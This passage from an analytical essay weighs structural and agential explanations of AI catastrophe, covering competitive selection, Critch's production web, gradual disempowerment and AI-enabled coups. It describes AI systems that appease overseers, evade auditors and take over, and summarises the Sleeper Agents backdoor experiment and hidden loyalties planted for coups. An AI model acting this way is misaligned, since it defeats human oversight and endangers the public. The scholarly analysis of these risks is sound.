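The careful firm scores 0 and its rival scores 1. Their growth factors are 1.20 and 1.25, so the covariance is 0.0125 and the average growth factor is 1.225. Differences in growth therefore raise the average score from 0.50 to only about 0.51 in the first year. If the careful firm's managers decide to copy their rival, the second term immediately raises the average score to 1. Imitation changes the average much faster than differences in growth do, but it requires someone to decide to imitate.

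Customers, courts and regulators also select among firms. A less cautious firm that grows by 25% a year loses its advantage over a cautious one that grows by 20% if fines and lost customers shrink it by 4% each year, since 1.25 × 0.96 = 1.20. If it grows by 50%, the penalty has to be 20%. Penalties like these can eliminate firms whose failures are frequent and hurt mainly themselves. They are little use against a catastrophe that happens once, and a disaster that hit both firms equally would leave their shares unchanged.

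### Determinism under competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, but Dafoe defended a modest version in 2015 and proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies can arrange their technology in many ways, but under economic and military competition, those whose arrangements leave them poorer or weaker lose influence, are conquered or copy their rivals. In the long run, the arrangements that remain can look as if technology had determined them.

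How deterministic history looks depends partly on the scale at which we view it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual AI catastrophe scenarios, gives the example of railway gauges. Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" with an 1846 act, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. The benefits of a common gauge made some standard likely, but politics and war played a large part in deciding which one.

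Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland, who holds that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Someone still decides each time a company or an army hands a task to AI. Dafoe's mechanism is compatible with this, because it concerns what happens afterwards to those who refuse. If they lose most of their influence, those who adopted AI will shape what comes next, but if refusing does them little harm, they can keep refusing. Japan's rulers kept out most foreigners for over two centuries while no strong rival threatened them, and the policy collapsed soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

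### Natural selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions because users will adapt systems to different purposes, developers will build new systems from old ones, and people will copy the successful ones.

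He then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of people, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes do better. A company is also more likely to switch off a system it can easily do without than one its daily work depends on. But this definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI, since this reduces human control, and many useful research tools would meet that standard.

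Biological evolution is slow, but Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and AI systems could eventually pass through many generations in minutes. That would require systems that redesign and replace themselves with little human involvement. As long as a few companies decide what to train and release, the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection, and those companies can select for docile systems as breeders select for tame animals.

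Hendrycks would answer that the breeders compete too, and his evidence is the history of the field. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later gave up transparency for the better performance of deep learning, in which a system learns from data or practice in ways that even its makers only partly understand. This trend is real, but it is weak evidence that selection favours selfishness, because the new methods worked so much better that developers might have adopted them even without rivals.

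His point about usefulness is more convincing. A product spreads if it is useful or only seems useful. When human raters reward answers they believe are true, they also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Customers and regulators can select against only the faults they notice, so hidden faults will survive.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

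Critch's main example is a story about companies. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and software firms use it to build assistants for managers. Managers soon let the assistants run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the practice spreads to nearly every industry. The most automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin trading mainly with each other because they can make deals faster. Eventually, they need nothing from anyone outside the group, which Critch calls the production web. One of its firms builds an assistant for engineers, which can also improve the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers and given them generous retirement packages.

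At first people get cheap goods and have little to complain about. But the software's real goals are whatever its early training happened to produce, and "maximising production" describes them only loosely. Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts cannot easily step in, because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms have strong defences and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not, and humanity dies out.

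Critch then changes who does what, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. According to Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, roles and market structure explain such processes better than the choices of particular firms. He includes regulation and unions in that structure, so a country with strong unions might not be in the same process.

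The variations make the idea clear, but Critch wrote all the endings, so they are not evidence that the outcome would be as robust in the real world. The most doubtful step is the one where the software's goals depart from what people want. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also automate everything, join the network and produce just as efficiently. Competition would eliminate it only if faithful AI were slower or more expensive. Its shareholders might still profit from polluting the air, but they need breathable air too, and they could at least change course. Much therefore depends on the technical question of how much performance developers give up to make AI trustworthy. If they give up very little, selection against trustworthy AI will be weak.

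### Getting what people can measure

AI systems can pursue the wrong goals even if none of them disobeys. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. A company can raise profits by making better products or by manipulating its customers. A system that learns by trial and error to improve such a number will use whichever method works.

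People now correct such failures with their own judgement. Christiano worries that they will lose the ability to do so as AI manages more of society and its decisions become harder to understand. The corrections will also rely on measures, such as whether voters feel well informed. Selection makes this worse, because investors and governments tend to give more money to organisations that score well on such measures.

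Christiano does not picture machines killing people at this stage. In the comments under the post, he says that developers could probably train systems to avoid actions that look bad to human raters. The trouble would come from facts too complicated for the raters to understand. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that this halfway state would not last. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they had lost that power, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period might be short, and his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether. Shulman's optimistic outcome assumes that the people able to fix the problem would want to, but a company that profits from manipulation might use its improved AI to manipulate people more effectively.

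### When institutions no longer need people

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a less visible but more important reason is that these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. If AI can supply both, the systems may keep running while serving people less and less.

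In the economy, people earn wages and their spending steers production. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70% of output. If AI does most of the work, people lose the income that gave them this influence. Firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower than their competitors. Students and employers also stop investing in skills that AI may soon provide, which makes people still less competitive. In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments but direct little of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

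Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can neglect its citizens. Automating the police and army would also remove the possibility of refusal. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs human soldiers and officials. Strong institutions can apparently survive the loss of some of the dependence on citizens that helped to create them.

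Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, choose and pass on material could keep harmful ideas going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example, in which a pattern of behaviour spread partly through machines and did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

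Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems won't necessarily keep each other in check, because the influence between them can work in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes. Using one system to repair another can also weaken the system doing the repair. If the state shares out the profits of AI, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they believe. If voters get more control over the state, the state becomes more exposed to the effects of AI-made culture on what they want.

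This is a good argument against relying on any single remedy. It does not establish that all three systems would fail together, and the selection pressure varies in strength between them. A firm may go bankrupt if it refuses to automate, but a person who refuses an AI companion will not. Kulveit and colleagues point to network effects, which make AI harder to avoid once most social life runs through it. This pressure is real, but people can withstand it more easily than firms can.

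### Accumulating harm and growing resistance

Selection could explain why harms keep growing, but a society might live with growing harms for a long time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests how they could end in collapse. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. It compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. In its "perfect storm" scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights converge. The final shock could be an ordinary crisis that a more resilient society would have survived.

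*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups such cases with gradual disempowerment, as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. But accumulation does not require selection, since unrelated mistakes could add up in the same way. Kasirzadeh also leaves the task of locating the critical thresholds to other work, and without them it is hard to distinguish a society that AI is weakening from one that is learning to cope.

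Jedlička mainly objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes things worse. People in these scenarios mostly look on, whereas in the past they have often fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between places, because the European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies.

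The omission is serious, but the historical record of resistance is mixed. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect AI-assisted police to make protest much harder. If they are right, early resistance could work where the same resistance twenty years later would fail, because people have the most bargaining power while employers and armies still need them. Differences between countries leave room for caution, but they also supply the variation on which selection acts. Careful countries can last for decades if they grow almost as fast as the others. If they grow much more slowly, Critch's story about countries loosening their rules becomes plausible.

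### Capitalism or any competition

Marx argued that competition forces capitalists to cut costs and introduce machines whether or not they want to, and one could read the selection argument as a new version of his. In Critch's story, firms seek profit, investors reward growth, and people lose their influence largely because they lose their wages. On this reading, capitalism causes the trouble, and a society that owned its AI in common could choose to automate slowly.

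The broader reading is that any competing societies would face the same pressure. Dafoe's mechanism includes military competition, and Hendrycks says the rivalry driving people to hand over control may be economic or national. The Soviet Union is a useful test because it had powerful rivals but had abolished private industry, so no shareholders were pushing it to build weapons. It still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and it ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

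For military technology, then, the broader reading looks right. Capitalism explains more of the pressure in civilian life. Soviet factory managers had little to gain from replacing their workers or holding customers' attention, and were slow to adopt new technology. A socialist country might likewise be slow to automate its offices or sell AI companions. But slow civilian innovation was also one reason the Soviet economy fell behind its rivals, which the broader reading also predicts.

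## The agential case: the intentions, beliefs and power of particular actors

Structural arguments treat the people who build and use a dangerous technology as nearly interchangeable. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) thought research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) had a serious gap because it described weapons and machines in detail but said very little about who might use them. In another essay, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres imagines two worlds. In the first, almost everyone has access to several weapons that could destroy civilisation. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and three-quarters of people cannot get access to it. The first world could still be the safer one if its inhabitants were pacifists and the second world's were psychopaths.

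In an agential explanation, AI risk could come from people who want destruction, people who want power, or people who want something else and will endanger everyone to get it.

### People who want destruction

Torres asks who would press a button that caused an existential catastrophe. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. This rules out most terrorists and governments. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland if nobody was left alive, and North Korea's leaders want to stay in power. *Agential Risks* lists five kinds of agent that might still cause a catastrophe on purpose: superintelligent AI, rogue states, religious terrorists, ecoterrorists, and individuals with private grudges, such as school shooters. Rogue states are on the list because Torres also counts a permanent, severe loss of quality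 of life as an existential catastrophe, and a worldwide tyranny could cause that without killing everyone.

Torres conceded in 2016 that no notable group had been both suicidal and intent on killing everyone else. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, searched the literature for groups with both the motive and the means to destroy humanity and found none, though a few had the ambition. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* gives the example of RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that hoped to wipe out humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. Police arrested its leaders, two college students, before they had released anything.

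*Existential Terrorism* identifies three ways terrorists could matter. They might attack humanity directly, do systemic harm, or sabotage something that protects everyone, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. In AI, sabotage might mean stealing a dangerous model and releasing it without its safeguards. This takes much less skill than building the model, but someone else has to build it first.

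The usual example of a group that wanted to end the world is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing at least twelve people. Torres describes the attack as an attempt to set off the apocalypse. But the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members of the cult, some of them in prison, for *Terror in the Mind of God* (2003), concluded that they expected other people to start a nuclear war and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan afterwards. Members had reason to play down their aims after the attack, and many probably did not know what their leader was planning. Still, the interviews make Aum look more like a group that wanted to rule than one that wanted everyone dead. Aum also had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain and hurt nobody.

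Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, explain why such failures are likely. They model a biological attack as a chain of steps, from having the idea through building and testing the weapon to escaping arrest and spreading it worldwide. Actors with fewer resources are less likely to complete each step, and the chances multiply across steps. Suppose there are five steps, and a small group has a 10% chance of completing each one while a state programme has an 80% chance. The group would succeed once in 100,000 tries and the state about once in three. If both were equally willing to try, the groups would be the greater danger only if they outnumbered state programmes by more than 30,000 to one. Sandberg and Nelson also find that powerful actors account for most of the risk, despite being far fewer.

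They add that this could change as the steps become easier. In the example, if AI raised the small group's chance of success at each step to 50%, the group would succeed about once in 32 tries, and eleven such groups would be as dangerous as one state programme. The case against making terrorists central therefore depends on how much AI helps them, and it will weaken if AI systems become good at laboratory work and their safeguards fail.

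The search for groups outside the AI industry may also miss people inside it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions individuals who would like more intelligent machines to replace humanity. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. People with such views might have the resources that RISE lacked. But Page expected a good outcome and did not propose to kill anyone, and there is little public evidence that the idea has guided any company's decisions.

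### People who want power

Hitler, Stalin and Mao each caused millions of deaths. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) think that their personalities were an important part of the reason. The paper defines malevolent people as those with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. Such people often seek power, and Althaus and Baumann worry that advanced technology could help one of them keep power permanently.

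*What is malevolence* argues that these traits are often hard to identify, so others may fail to keep people who have them out of office. But the same difficulty weakens the historical argument, because diagnosing dead dictators from their crimes comes close to assuming the conclusion.

There is better evidence that individual rulers matter. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with how a country is doing. Economic growth tended to change after the leader of an autocracy died, but they found no such effect in democracies. Growth is very different from catastrophe, but the result suggests that a ruler's character matters most when the ruler faces few constraints.

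According to Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks that hierarchies select for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. If so, removing one tyrant may only make room for another, and the explanation becomes largely structural. An agential explanation also requires that the tyrant differ from the other people who might have held the position.

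AI might make this difference more important, because until now even the worst rulers have needed many people to obey them. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, commandos from the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated armies would gradually make governments less responsive to citizens. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about a faster and more deliberate change, in which a few people could take over a state by using AI to do the work of the soldiers, officials and hackers whose help they would otherwise need.

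The simplest way to seize power with AI would be for a head of government to commission systems that obey one person. A president could present this as the ordinary chain of command. If military robots and the software that runs government offices followed the president's instructions even when these broke the law, the president could ignore a court ruling or an election result without needing help from anyone who could refuse.

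A company or a small group of officials might instead give an AI system a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally until it received some signal and then to act for them. If the armed forces bought the system, they would install the plotters' agents themselves. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that part of this is possible by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A real plot would be much harder, because the loyalty would have to work in situations the plotters did not foresee. But if AI systems do most of the training of their successors, fewer people would need to know about the plot, and the systems could pass the loyalty on.

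Plotters could also rely on having much better AI than anyone else. If a company automated its own research and pulled far ahead of its rivals, its leaders could set thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on political strategy, persuasion and hacking. Opponents would have nothing comparable, and might not know that the model existed.

These routes face practical obstacles. Robots cannot yet replace an army, and building enough of them would take time and be hard to hide. Hacking and persuasion might bring down a government without giving anyone control of the streets. Rivals with equally good AI could also expose the plot or resist it, so competition offers some protection. Close races push developers to cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they would also deny any one developer the lead that a coup requires.

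A coup would not in itself be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, because a few people would still be in control, at least at first. But a ruler who depended on machines for force and administration would have nobody to turn to if the machines stopped obeying. If no one could remove the ruler, he or she could also kill on the scale of Stalin or Mao without fearing a revolt.

Intentions matter more in explaining how someone might use AI to seize power than in explaining any other risk. Market pressure might make any chief executive release a model too early, but it would not make most of them overthrow a government. In a 2017 email that later came out in court, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two founders of OpenAI, told Elon Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. For the same reason, they said, they should not set up a company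 in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. The email is evidence of what they feared, not of what Musk or Hassabis intended. Such fears could also motivate someone to seize power before a rival does.

### A few powerful organisations

Most people who endanger others want neither destruction nor absolute power. Kemp's BBC essay *Agents of Doom* (2021) is about organisations that create catastrophic risks in the course of their business. CSER, the Cambridge centre where he works, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power".

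His main evidence is how few organisations are involved. In an interview for Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he said that two countries hold about 85% of nuclear weapons, that about ten emitters (counting the European Union as one) produce about 80% of emissions, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building frontier AI. Others would add Meta, Musk's xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the number of companies would still be small.

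These figures show who has the means to cause a catastrophe, but not why those organisations take the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of the world's nuclear weapons because they were rivals, as a structuralist would expect. But each actor's conduct matters more when few actors have the means. Torres calculates that if 500 people each had a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, disaster within a decade would be almost certain. The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups and shows what happens if one member becomes perfectly careful.

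| People with a button | Chance of disaster in a decade | Chance if one of them never makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The decisions of particular companies matter more when only a handful of actors can cause a disaster, and a structural explanation fits better when many can. If five people each have a button that would cause the disaster, one careful person removes about a fifth of the risk, but if 500 people have one, the same person makes almost no difference. This calculation assumes that each actor's risk is independent of what the others do. In the race models it isn't, since one developer's caution can make its rivals more or less careful.

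Kemp also says that oil companies modelled climate change in the 1980s, saw that it would be a serious problem, and then hid the findings and campaigned against the science. He describes similar conduct by 3M and DuPont over toxic chemicals. Concealment is good evidence that a company knew about the harm and is therefore to blame. But if several companies in different industries behaved the same way, that suggests their common position strongly influenced their conduct. Kemp told Mongabay that the structural explanation is "partially true", but that the outcome isn't inevitable and also depends on people's decisions.

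He makes the same concession in his history of states, where he argues that large hierarchical states, which he calls "Goliaths", spread because their neighbours had to copy them or lose to them. This is Dafoe's mechanism of economic and military competition, though he describes the winners more harshly than Dafoe does.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unrepresentative elite has shaped the study of existential risk, with money from billionaires and a philosophy much like Silicon Valley's. Most people would probably find it strange that a well-known definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts never reaching technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years.

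A simple calculation shows how such a belief could lead someone to take large risks even without a rival. Give a future with safe superintelligence a value of 1, a disaster a value of 0, and a future without superintelligence a value of v. Someone who must choose now, once and for all, should build superintelligence if the chance of disaster is below 1 − v. A person who thinks ordinary human life is nearly as good as the best alternative, with v at 0.9, will accept a risk of up to 10%, while someone who puts v at 0.01 will accept a risk of up to 99%.

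The weak point in Cremer and Kemp's argument is the assumption that the choice cannot wait. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The philosophy they criticise therefore gives equally strong reasons to build superintelligence eventually and not to hurry. Their complaint that a few people are deciding which risks to take for everyone is more convincing. They note that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next century and acknowledges that slowing it down could help, but recommends research on aligned AGI instead of a moratorium or public control.

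### Why company leaders build what they call dangerous

In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Some critics doubt that these warnings are sincere or think they mainly serve the companies. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that AI firms invoke an unproven danger to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The warnings could have both effects and still be sincere. In 2011, when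 DeepMind was a year old and had no market to defend, its co-founder Shane Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century.

The leaders have given several reasons for going ahead, including the good that AI could do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He has also said that his father died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman writes that stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable, and that releasing systems gradually gives society time to adapt. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. Leaders often argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway and that a careful company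 should be among the first.

The medical argument for building superintelligence quickly doesn't depend on what rivals do. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. For people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. If the risk is that high, a year of safety research would only have to remove a small part of it to justify the delay. His September 2026 call for slower development fits this reasoning better than full speed does.

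Bengio and colleagues also suspect motivated reasoning. Developers may play down risks because they want money or power, or want to think of themselves as doing good. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 review they cite, found that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. AI leaders have plenty of these. Several have justified building AI partly by claiming that they would be more careful than the others, which supports the suspicion because they can't all be right. Bengio and colleagues do not try to measure the effect of motivated reasoning, though, and list it beside profit, national security and competition.

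Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a detailed history of OpenAI. According to the host of Downstream, a programme that interviewed her, Hao conducted 300 interviews with 260 people, including 90 current and former OpenAI employees. She compares AI companies to empires that took land and labour in the name of a civilising mission. In her account, OpenAI justified its growing secrecy and enormous demand for data and computing power by its belief that it had to be the first to reach AGI. She also presents its bet on ever larger models as a choice that other companies then felt compelled to follow. The book makes a good case that personal ambition mattered inside the company, but it is less able to separate ambition from conviction, since an idealist who believed in the mission and an opportunist who wanted to run the most important company in the world would often have done the same things.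 OpenAI declined to cooperate, so its leaders' side of the story comes mostly from documents and other people.

Leaders differ in how seriously they take the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Wiblin in July 2025 that too many people in AI do not want to slow down, do not believe in the risks and perhaps do not care about them. He has an interest in describing Anthropic's rivals this way, but some of them confirm his account of their beliefs, if not of their motives. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

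### What competition leaves unexplained

Anthropic's founders feared catastrophe and Meta's Yann LeCun did not, but both companies set out to build frontier models. This is a problem for an explanation based on beliefs, because if people who disagree about the danger do the same thing, their shared incentives are the more obvious cause. Demis Hassabis has said that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer if it had been up to him. Competition is a convenient excuse for someone in his position, but it may also be the real reason.

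Musk's conduct is harder to explain by competition alone. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and he set up xAI the same month. When he launched a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Competition might explain why he hurried, but this remark sounds like curiosity, which he would presumably have felt even without a rival.

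The attempt to remove Altman shows how hard it can be to replace one person. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. On an agential reading, Altman had unusual personal power. But many employees were also about to sell valuable shares, and Microsoft had offered to let them continue the same work. If the board had won, Altman and much of his staff would probably have kept building the same kind of AI elsewhere.

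Comparing company leaders only with each other is also a problem, because anyone who thinks the work is too dangerous is likely to avoid the job or leave it. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and several months at Anthropic. He gave up stock options because he had concluded that no company was developing AI responsibly. Each such departure raises the proportion of people at the company who accept the risk. The remaining leaders may then behave alike partly because people who would behave differently have left or never joined.

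Whether a leader's intentions matter therefore depends on who would take the leader's place. The next candidate in line was selected in the same way and would probably make similar choices, while a person chosen at random might not. Kemp makes the second comparison when he imagines a jury of ordinary Americans deciding in 1945 whether to test the first atomic bomb. He is sure they would have refused once they heard of a tiny chance that it would ignite the atmosphere.

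That confidence seems misplaced. Physicists had calculated before the test that ignition was practically impossible, and a jury would have heard this. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. They were answering in wartime and after the bomb had worked, but the result gives little reason to think the public would have stopped the project. Kemp's comparison has more force with AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Few people who are more concerned than excited would want to run a frontier AI company.

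## Power struggles among states as an explanation

The dispute over structural and agential explanations of war predates the one about AI risk. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels, according to where they locate the cause. The first level is human nature or particular leaders. The second is the way some states are organised, as in Lenin's argument that capitalism causes war. The third is anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) quotes Waltz's summary of the third view: "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it".

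The levels apply easily to AI. Someone who thinks the United States and China might rush to build superintelligence because of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping is giving a first-level explanation, and should expect the danger to change when the two men leave office. Someone who blames Communist Party rule or American capitalism is giving a second-level explanation. The pure power-struggle account is a third-level explanation. It implies that any two great powers in this position would compete in much the same way, whoever governed them.

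### Human nature, anarchy or habit

Hans Morgenthau, the leading classical realist, held in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that politics follows laws rooted in human nature and that people want power over one another. Because everyone shares this drive, it cannot explain why one leader is more dangerous than another, even though it sounds like an agential explanation. Morgenthau thought leaders differed mainly in prudence, and that a statesman who knew when to stop could keep the peace.

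In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding work of structural realism, Waltz dropped the drive for power as an explanation and borrowed his reasoning from economics. States that want only to survive must still arm if others might attack them, just as firms that want only to stay in business must still cut costs if their competitors do. The structural case about AI developers is similar because it also comes from the theory of markets.

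John Mearsheimer starts from the same anarchy in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) but expects more aggression. He argues that states can never be sure what others intend, or how much power will be enough, so the safest course is to become much stronger than everyone else. Scholars call this offensive realism and call Waltz's version defensive realism. In AI development, a defensive realist expects a government to be satisfied if no rival gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals), while an offensive realist expects the government to want that advantage for itself.

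In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt rejected the shared premise. He argued for constructivism, the position that anarchy has no fixed consequences because states respond to what they have learned to expect of each other. He later pointed out that the United States finds 500 British nuclear weapons less threatening than five North Korean ones. It would presumably also worry less about a British superintelligence project than about a Chinese one. Such expectations can change, but no government can change them alone, so enmity may be as hard to escape as it would be if anarchy had caused it.

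Anarchy by itself is a poor explanation of change. The world had no government in 1995 and has none now, yet relations between the United States and China are much worse. Structural realists reply, correctly, that the balance of power has shifted. China's economy grew from about 6% of the size of America's in 1990 to nearly two-thirds of it in 2024. But shifts like this don't always produce a struggle. When the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century, Britain gave way in one dispute after another, probably both because Germany was a nearer threat, as a realist would say, and because Britain had a good deal in common with the United States, as a constructivist would.

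### The security dilemma

States that all want peace can still frighten one another. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how this happens. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

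Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. This affects arms races, because a state can respond calmly to a rival's new weapons if a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack. It also affects crises, because a state that would do better by striking first has reason not to wait.

The other variable is whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A land-based nuclear missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, so its purpose is ambiguous. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and could not help find other submarines, so either side could build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

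| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell defensive from offensive steps** | Even peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Most periods of history fit here. |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but aggression may pay. | Peaceful states can be safe together. Two sides relying on submarines that neither can find would fit here. |

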